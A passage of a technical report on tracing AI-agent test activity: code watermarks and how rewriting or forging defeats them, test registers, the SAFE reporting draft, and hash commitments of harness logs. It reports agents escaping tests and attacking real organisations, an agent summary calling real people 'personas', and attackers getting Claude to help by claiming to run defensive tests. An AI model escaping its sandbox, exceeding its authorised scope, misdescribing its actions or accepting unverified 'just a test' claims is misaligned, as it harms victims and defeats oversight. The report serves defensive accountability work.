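| Choi and colleagues | STONE | Eight renamed variables | 43% | 40% |

The first three rows come from *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* by Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024), who made the changes automatically without affecting what the programs did. Single functions of around 100 tokens were too short to test, so they combined three at a time. Renaming one variable changes it everywhere in the program, so this small edit can badly damage the watermark.

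Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *CODE ACROSTIC*, found that much of SWEET's signal was in the natural language around the code. A responder usually finds the program without the model's explanation, so the lower figure, for code alone, is the relevant one. The figure for the paper's own method, which marks only tokens that follow certain secret cue words, also fell from 85% to 35%.

Reformatting can disturb these marks because spaces and line breaks are tokens too. Reformatting doesn't affect the mark designed by Choi and colleagues, which a program adds after the model finishes writing. The program changes the style of variable names and swaps equivalent expressions, such as a < b and b > a. These choices encode a 24-bit number, enough for about 16.8 million values. An evaluator's harness could add this mark to each file without the developer's help, though the agent might notice the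 odd variable names and tidy them up.

Rewriting by another language model does much more damage. When Choi and colleagues asked four strong models to refactor marked files, the mark survived in at most 1.6% of the files. In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a similar mark to withstand rewriting and tested it on rewritten programs that still worked. After the model MiMo-V2.5-Pro rewrote the programs, their detector found 46% of the marked programs and wrongly flagged about 5% of unmarked ones.

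*CLASP* (2025) reports better watermark recovery after GPT-4o rewrites the code, because its detector compares the rewritten code with the most likely original. An evaluator would have the original in the test transcript, so they could compare the two programs directly and might not need a watermark.

A mark applied during writing has one big advantage over a canary string. If the agent rewrites its own code, the new version gets a new mark, because the same software still processes every token. AISI's agent used three versions of its malicious code on GitHub, and all three could have been marked. The agent can still lose the mark by passing the code to another company's model or running a program that scrambles it.

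The responder also has to choose which lines to test, because unmarked code lowers *z*. If the 200-token script from the example is part of a 1,000-token file and the other 800 tokens are unmarked, *z* for the whole file is only about 2.5. On a pull request, the responder can avoid this by testing only the lines that GitHub shows as new.

### How attackers imitate the mark

An attacker can learn a watermark from a model's outputs, without seeing the key, by finding which tokens the model favours in each context. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, used this method to write text that a detector accepted as marked. They could also add the mark to existing text. This succeeded at least 74% of the time when the detector was set to flag 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts.

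Another way to forge a watermark is to train a second model on the marked outputs. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), harmful text from such a model typically had a watermark score that only 1 in 500 unmarked texts would reach by chance. That score could mislead someone using a loose threshold, but it is below a *z* of 4.

Carmona and colleagues tested both kinds of forgery, and various ways of erasing the mark, on eight existing designs and their own, KeyedLex. Some forgers learned from 5,000 to 12,000 marked texts. The table gives results for five designs on English text from one small model. The detector was set to accept 5% of unmarked text as marked, so a forgery rate near 5% means the forger learned almost nothing.

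| Mark | What determines the favoured tokens, besides the key | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to the most damaging edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing, the list is fixed | 100% | 15% |
| Original method, short context | The previous token | 94% | 37% |
| Original method, longer context | Several previous tokens | 5% | 93% |
| SynthID-Text | Several previous tokens | 6% | 66% |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |

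A watermark based on a green list that rarely changes survives editing, but a forger sees the list often enough to learn it. Unlike green-list methods, Google's SynthID-Text keeps each token's overall probability the same and uses the key to decide which token is drawn. Anthropic uses a version of it. SynthID-Text is a better test marker than Unigram because, when tests are rare, resisting forgery matters far more than surviving edits.

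An evaluator can make a watermark harder for a forger to learn by using a separate key for tests. The forger would then have only the test files that left the test environment. If the tests shared a key with the public product, anyone could collect as many samples as they wanted. A shared key also wouldn't distinguish a test from a crime, since criminals can use the product too. *MCGMark* (2024), a watermark for tracing malicious code, likewise marks everything the model writes, whatever the user intends.

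Giving every run its own key makes false matches too likely. With 1,000 keys and a threshold of 4, an unmarked file has about a 3% chance of matching at least one key. Using one key for all tests avoids this, and the evaluator can still find which run produced the code by searching the transcripts for it.

A thief who already has a marked file doesn't need to learn the key. If they change 10 tokens in the 200-token script, perhaps to send stolen data to a new address, the script still has a *z* of about 5. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) calls this piggyback spoofing. It is the same problem as a PromptLock sample with a new Bitcoin address, and this kind of spoofing is easier when the mark survives editing better.

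One defence against learned forgeries is to switch between several keys at random, as in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025). Genuine text matches one key, while text from a forger who learned from outputs marked with different keys usually matches several. This method doesn't catch a piggyback forgery, which still matches only the key of the file it came from.

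### Compiled programs and shell commands

Compiling a program replaces the tokens the model wrote with machine instructions, so the detector has none of those tokens to count. Decompiling the program into source code doesn't restore them. *DuCodeMark* (2026) reports that compiling and decompiling C code effectively removed two other kinds of source-code mark used to protect training data. Text that the program stores for later use often survives compilation, as the printed canary string did.

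Compiled programs can also have watermarks. *MATRIX* (2026) describes methods that reorder a program's functions or add hidden behaviour during compilation. A harness could use these methods to mark any tools the agent compiled in it.

Shell commands are usually too short to test. With *g* at 0.5, a text needs at least 16 tokens to reach a *z* of 4, even if all of them are green. A responder could join the commands from a whole session, as Suresh and colleagues joined functions. However, the detector needs the original text, split into tokens exactly as the model split it, and logs may shorten commands or leave some out.

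Researchers have also tried marking an agent's choice of actions, since an observer may see only those actions (*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, 2026). In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a key biases the agent's choice from a list of possible actions, such as the links and buttons on a web page. The agent's owner logs the probabilities so that someone can check the choices later. The method does not mark free text, such as a search query. A hacking agent can type almost any command, so it has no complete list of actions to choose from.

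### Who can check it

Checking most of these marks requires the secret key, so a responder must know whom to ask and be willing to send them the code. Desyatirikov tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by asking the model thousands of times to choose between words such as "plums" and "limes". Ten versions of a published test found no watermark in a model that Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the result was inconclusive because the model refused 44% of the requests, more often in some conditions than in others. A responder with a single file would have far less data than these tests used.

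Choi and colleagues propose a central service that would hold every provider's key and could check a file against all of them in under a second. But if the service answered queries from anyone, an agent could keep editing a file until the mark disappeared. This would take only a few dozen queries for a file with 10 to 30 places to change. A forger could also test a fake on the service before using it.

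Publishing the key would let anyone check the mark, but also forge it. *DHMark* (2026) therefore distinguishes public detection from public verifiability, in which anyone can check a mark but only the authorised issuer can make one. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) achieves this by hiding a digital signature in the text. The software generates several possible continuations and keeps one that encodes the next part of the signature.

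Signatures are hard to embed in predictable code because they are long and such code has little room for hidden data. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that a mark can in principle be robust, unforgeable and publicly checkable, but that current embedding methods aren't robust enough to make this practical. The definition of "unforgeable" in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) doesn't count text copied closely from the model's real output as a forgery, so a thief could still reuse a test tool along with its mark.

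A responder who asks whether code carries a secret-key mark currently has to trust the key holder's answer. *DHMark* mentions a scheme called PVMark, in which the key holder runs the detector and proves mathematically that it ran correctly, without revealing the key. This would be useful to a company whose systems an agent had broken into, because the evaluator may have reasons to deny that the code came from its test.

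## Registers of tests, from the 2018 DNC false alarm to the SAFE proposal

In August 2018 a fake login page led the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the US Democratic Party's national organisation, to tell the FBI that someone was trying to get into its voter database. The DNC then learned that the party's Michigan branch had ordered a test. A hidden mark in the page would not have helped people who didn't know whose key to check, and a visible notice would have spoiled the test. The DNC needed a record of planned tests, or a call from somebody who knew about this one.

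### Two days in August

The fake page imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, the web service Democratic campaigns use to access the party's voter data. In the early hours of 21 August, two companies warned Bob Lord, the DNC's chief security officer, about it: Lookout, which searches the internet for threats, and DigitalOcean, which was hosting the page. Barrow (2018), in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*, reports that both companies and VoteBuilder's supplier agreed with Lord that this was a nearly complete phishing attack. The next step would have been emails luring party officials to enter their passwords on the page. DigitalOcean suspended the account, and the DNC alerted the FBI the same day, according to The Washington Times (2018).

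On Wednesday morning Lord told the state parties. The DNC locked voter-file accounts across the country, which disrupted some canvassing and phone banking less than three months before the midterm elections (VICE, *Democrats scared the shit out of themselves*). The DNC announced the attempted hack that day and withdrew the announcement late that night (Good, 2018, *DNC now says earlier attempt to hack voter database*).

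Accounts differ on who ran the test. Barrow attributes it to a web contractor hired by the Michigan Democrats, and The Washington Times to volunteer hackers. Gizmodo's *DNC now says hacking attempt was just a phishing test* names DigiDems, a group that trains technology staff for campaigns, and quotes the group's explanation that the test "tripped an external alarm".

Lord said he wanted to encourage phishing tests but that testers must notify the other organizations involved. This test involved several, because the page imitated one company's product, was hosted on another company's servers and could have exposed the national party's data. The testers seem to have thought of it as an internal exercise for one state.

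A phone call to Michigan on Tuesday might not have revealed the test. Barry Goodman, an influential DNC member from the state, told Barrow that he and other prominent Democrats there hadn't known about it. The DNC learned that it was a test only when further investigation identified the holder of the DigitalOcean account. The hosting company's customer records were presumably the closest thing to a register, and they existed before the first warning.

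Lord would have needed only a short entry, filed with him beforehand, that gave the page's address, the dates, the client and the phone number of someone who knew about the test. He could then have answered Lookout within minutes, the accounts would have stayed open, and any complaint about the test could have waited until morning. Without such an entry, the DNC was right to act. Mike Murray of Lookout, quoted by SecurityWeek, said of false alarms that "you don't know that they're false until you've showed up to investigate".

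### How red teams settle a find

Professional red teams prepare for this call before they start. A few people at the client know about the test, but the defenders don't. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for testing banks and other financial firms, calls these people the control team. CISA, which runs red-team exercises for US government bodies and critical infrastructure, calls them trusted agents.

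The red team logs its actions. A useful entry gives the time, the source address, the target machine, the account used and the hash of any file left behind. Suppose an analyst at a bank finds an unknown program on a payments server at 14:10 and takes the server off the network. The case moves up the usual chain until it reaches someone on the control team, often the head of security. That person sends the red team the time, the server's name and the file's hash.

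If the log has a matching entry, the control team knows the program came from the test. If it doesn't, the bank may have a real intruder, and the team should pause the test so that investigators don't have to separate two sets of traces. The team can still mistake an unlogged test program for an attack, or dismiss a real attack because it seems to match a vague entry.

In a secret exercise, the control team doesn't tell the analyst whether the activity is part of the test. The bank is paying to find out whether its defenders can detect an intruder and what they do next, and they would stop behaving normally if they could look up the red team's addresses. Detailed EU rules on such tests took effect in July 2025 for financial firms that regulators select. The rules require at least 12 weeks of active attack on live systems. The control team must hear of any detection by staff or suppliers and,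 where necessary, contain the escalation that follows, so that the analysts can keep investigating without anyone calling the police.

The analyst faces a deliberate false alarm, but the bank avoids the expensive part of it. This is reasonable because the bank agreed to the exercise and can end it at any time.

Deconfliction can also make people too relaxed. During an exercise at a US federal agency in 2023, CISA's red team broke in through an unpatched device and promptly told the trusted agents about it. The agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and didn't thoroughly investigate the affected servers. CISA doesn't attribute this to the agency knowing that the intruders were testers, but that knowledge makes it easy to put off an investigation.

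The log should also be kept after the test ends. In 2024 CISA reported on another exercise, in which its team entered a critical infrastructure organisation through a web shell, a small program that lets someone run commands on a web server from outside. A different company had left the web shell behind after an earlier security assessment. Someone could have removed it if a register of completed tests had listed every file still in place. But once CISA's team was using the web shell, an entry naming the first company would have misled responders about who was behind the activity, just as a provenance tag on reused code would.

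### A register that machines read

Some registers are checked automatically. Microsoft's email filter for businesses, Defender for Office 365, lets an administrator list phishing simulations that the company has ordered from outside firms. The administrator must enter at least one sending domain and one sending address, and can add the web links used in the simulation. The filter then delivers matching messages without raising its usual alerts. If another administrator submits one of these messages for analysis, an automatic reply identifies it as part of a simulation rather than a real threat.

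This suits a large company, where thousands of employees may report the same fake email on one morning. But it also automatically dismisses a real attack that uses an approved domain and an approved sending address. A criminal who learns the domain still has to send from an approved address, which is much harder than copying a line of text. However, a simulation firm may use the same servers for many clients, so a criminal who breaks into the firm or signs up as a customer may be able to meet both conditions. The company also has to delete the entry after the exercise, and the SigmaHQ exclusions show that people rarely do.

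The list works only for the company's own email. If the Michigan party had used such a list, its filter would have let the test emails through, but Lookout and DigitalOcean would still have seen the same suspicious page and had nowhere to look it up.

### Telling the model it is only a test

An attacker doesn't need to forge an entry in a register if simply claiming to be running a test is enough. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it named GTG-1002 and assessed to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack around thirty organisations, with AI carrying out 80–90% of the operation, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026). Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing.

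Claude was in a responder's position, since it had to decide whether the activity was a test, and it had only the operators' word. Any attacker can type the same claim. In the formula from the start of the report, if every test and every attack comes with the claim, *s* and *f* are both 1, and

P(test | claim) = *t* / (*t* + 1 − *t*) = *t*

The claim leaves the probability exactly where it was.

Permission for a test has to come from the owner of the target. A model's developer could ask the operator for a signed statement from each target and check the signature against the target's published key. GTG-1002 would have needed around thirty signed statements, one for each target. The requirement would be a nuisance for honest testers, especially small ones whose clients don't have published keys, and attackers could still use an open-weight model, where nobody would check for permission.

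Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving agents persistent cryptographic identifiers that critical infrastructure operators could check. These identifiers could have led GTG-1002's victims to Anthropic or to the account holder, but they wouldn't have shown whether anyone had authorised the activity. They also propose an international exchange that would combine warning signs from model developers and cloud companies, because an attack may span several of them. Such an exchange could also pass a victim's question to many evaluators at once.

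### Strangers have no control team

Deconfliction depends on an agreement made before the test. The victims of the AI evaluations in summer 2026 had no agreement with the testers, and Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, describes several of them as outside the contractual chain. They had no insider who knew of the test and no number to call. The evaluators couldn't have warned the victims because they hadn't chosen them as targets. For example, if they had honestly registered Claude's PyPI run, they would have listed a fictional company as the target.

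The argument for secrecy is also much weaker here. Testers can keep a test from a bank's analysts because the bank has agreed to it, but a stranger hasn't agreed to anything and should get the answer immediately, even if that ruins the evaluation.

Matching an alarm to a test takes work even when one company has the records of both. In a reader comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores recalls an agent called ROME that escaped during training at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Alibaba's cloud firewall caught it, and staff first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They traced the activity to their own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records. A responder at another organization would have only the equivalent of the firewall's log, because the training records would be at a company the responder may never have heard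 of.

### What SAFE would require

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a shared reporting system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the companies whose staff wrote it. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had become public in the previous two weeks.

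According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, SAFE members would have to report any AI system that accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but didn't, though SAFE may define them differently.

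Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A belief that the environment was simulated may explain an incident, but the incident must still be reported. That belief would otherwise be an obvious excuse, since Anthropic had just described agents that treated real companies as part of an exercise.

The deadlines below combine Axios' account with that of Cybersecurity Dive.

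| Time limit | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, subject to security, legal and investigative limits |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

Members would also keep the evidence, including prompts, tool calls, logs, credentials, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and a complete timeline, according to the account of the draft in Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). SAFE would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend controls. For agents that reach real systems by accident, it might recommend blocking outgoing traffic by default, limiting agents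 to a list of approved targets, and stopping them automatically when their permitted scope is uncertain.

SAFE is modelled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots confidentially report mistakes and near misses. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who wrote the CircleID article, once used the system after entering the edge of restricted airspace because of a garbled radio message. The report went to NASA, which doesn't regulate or employ pilots, and filing it promptly gave Accascina limited immunity. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run it, with governments as "non-controlling observers".

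It also has no formal legal protection for companies that report their own incidents, so an evaluator that reports a break-in may be giving evidence to the victim's lawyers. Flores doubts that lawmakers would grant AI developers immunity after the summer's incidents, and points out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot files a report. Nobody can observe AI evaluations that way. When an agent escapes, the outsiders most likely to see it are its victims, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

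The alliance moved under the Linux Foundation's governance on 2 September. The Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments that month. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had joined by then, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, so the draft's duties wouldn't have bound the two companies whose incidents preceded it. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own reporting framework in mid-September, along with six more incidents.

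### Reporting afterwards, registering beforehand

SAFE's deadlines would probably not have made much difference in July. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account within four business days of working out that their agents were responsible. Most of the delay came earlier, when a reporting duty couldn't yet have applied because the testing company didn't know it had anything to report.

The evaluator registers a test before anyone notices its effects, and a responder who notices them can start the inquiry. But the evaluator has to write the entry without knowing what the agent will do. That works for a phishing page with a fixed address, but not for an agent that escapes from a supposedly sealed test.

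The two could support each other. A responder who finds signs of an AI agent could ask SAFE, or a body like it, which members were running offensive tests that day. Each member would then have to search its records instead of relying on its test plan. The draft already invites evaluation, hosting and cloud companies to join, and they can often connect an address to a customer, as DigitalOcean could. But the published accounts of SAFE don't describe such a service or any duty to register a test in advance.

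Evaluators would be reluctant to put clients' names and test dates in an advance register, which might also reveal an unreleased model. They could instead keep the records themselves and publish only a hash of them.

### A hash published in advance

Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness is like an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. In the design that follows, the evaluator seals the harness's recording during the test and opens the relevant part if a responder asks. The sealed value is called a cryptographic commitment.

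The evaluator first posts a hash of the test plan. The plan can't include what the agent will do, so the evaluator also seals the run records every hour:

1. The harness records each action, with the time, the command, the destination and the hash of any file sent out. It adds a long random value to each record.
2. Software that the agent can't reach hashes every record together with its random value. It then hashes the results in pairs, and those results in pairs, until a single hash is left, called the root.
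3. The evaluator signs the root together with the run number and the previous hour's root, and posts it in a public log that nobody can backdate.
4. When a responder sends details of a find, the evaluator searches the records and reveals any that match.

With four records, the software calculates *a* = H(random value 1, record 1), where H is the hash function, and calculates *b*, *c* and *d* from the other three in the same way. Then

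root = H( H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*) )

To reveal record 3, the evaluator sends the record, its random value, *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The responder calculates *c* from the record and its random value, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a*, *b*), and checks that this gives the published root. The other three records stay secret. This method, known as a Merkle tree, needs few hashes even for large batches. AISI's 122 runs contained just over 212,000 messages. If AISI had sealed them all in one batch, it could have proved that any one message was in the batch by sending 18 hashes, which is enough for up to 262,144 (2^18) records.

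Suppose a responder at shop.example discovers on 16 September that someone logged in at 09:42 UTC two days earlier and uploaded a file called cache7.php. The responder tells an evaluator the time and the server's name but not the filename. The evaluator replies with a record from 09:42 that contains the command for uploading cache7.php. The root covering that record has been in the public log since 10:00 on 14 September.

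The evaluator can't have written the record after the responder called. The filename the responder held back also makes a coincidence very unlikely. This is better evidence of origin than ESET had for PromptLock and Bootkitty, whose developers came forward after ESET had published its findings.

### What the hash doesn't prove

A criminal can also seal a record of a break-in and reveal it later. The hash proves that someone knew about the activity at the time, not that anyone permitted it. The responder therefore needs a list of real evaluators' keys, like the key registries for web traffic, to check that one of them signed the root.

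A dishonest evaluator could post ten plans naming ten targets, then reveal whichever one suited it. Numbering the runs and linking each root to the one before exposes the extra plans, and an auditor could demand to see all of them. An evaluator could also refuse to reveal anything. Nobody can open the hash without the record and its random value, so only a contract or a law could force the evaluator to cooperate.

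It is harder for an evaluator to prove that a test did not target a responder's address than to prove that it did. The software could sort each batch by destination address before hashing it. The evaluator could then reveal the records immediately before and after the place where the responder's address would appear, and show that nothing lies between them. But this proves only that the sealed log has no record of the address. The harness may have missed the action, for example if the agent left a program on someone else's machine that later attacked shop.example on its own.

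The harness logs the agent's commands before they leave, so the records include commands sent through a relay. This is an advantage over signed web requests, which lose their signature at the relay. In OpenAI's case, the records would have shown the agents' commands to the outside machine.

The hash would protect a false record too, so the harness has to log the agent's actions rather than the agent's account of them. Mythos 5's summary, for example, called real people "personas". Lowenstein Sandler notes a related weakness in AISI's evidence, which is that the developers gave AISI only summaries of their models' reasoning. AISI cautions that these may be less faithful than the original. Hashing a summary would not make it more faithful, so the log of commands matters more.

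Hardware could help show that the logging software was genuine. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it was taking on TRACE, a specification from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others for hardware-backed evidence of what an AI agent ran. If the evaluator attached such evidence to each root, a responder could check that the approved software had produced that root. But TRACE doesn't provide the advance commitment, and the hardware evidence can't show whether someone configured the software to leave things out.

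### What it leaks

The random values keep outsiders from guessing what a hash contains, but the timing of the posts can still reveal a test, as with Sigstore's public log. The evaluator should post a root every hour, even when no test is running. The number of hashes in a proof also roughly shows how many records the batch holds, unless the evaluator pads every batch to the same size with dummy records.

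Revealing a record is riskier than publishing its hash, because the record may contain a working exploit or another victim's password. The evaluator can put the time and target of each action in one record and the command in another, then reveal only what the responder needs. The evaluator should also check that the person asking controls the affected system, because a criminal could pose as a victim to find out what a new model can do.

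Responders also reveal information when they make inquiries. A company that asks five evaluators about a break-in tells five outsiders that it was breached, perhaps before it tells its own customers. Sending only a hash of the suspicious IP address wouldn't hide much, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds.

### Who answers the phone

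A published hash doesn't stop an agent or speed up the first call. The responder still has to suspect a test, find the right evaluator and reach someone who can search the records. The evaluator must also have kept the records and the random values, or the hash is useless. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to work out which of their records would survive for 90 days. That is too short for this purpose, because Anthropic was still reporting on an incident from January eight weeks after it found its first three incidents.

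An outside organisation with readable copies of the test records could answer responders at any hour, even before the evaluator's staff know that anything is wrong. It would also be a very attractive target for attackers. To limit what a break-in would expose, the evaluator could give it only the times, destination addresses and file hashes, and keep the commands and the stolen data itself. In 2018 the DNC would have needed only one address from such a record to recognise the test.
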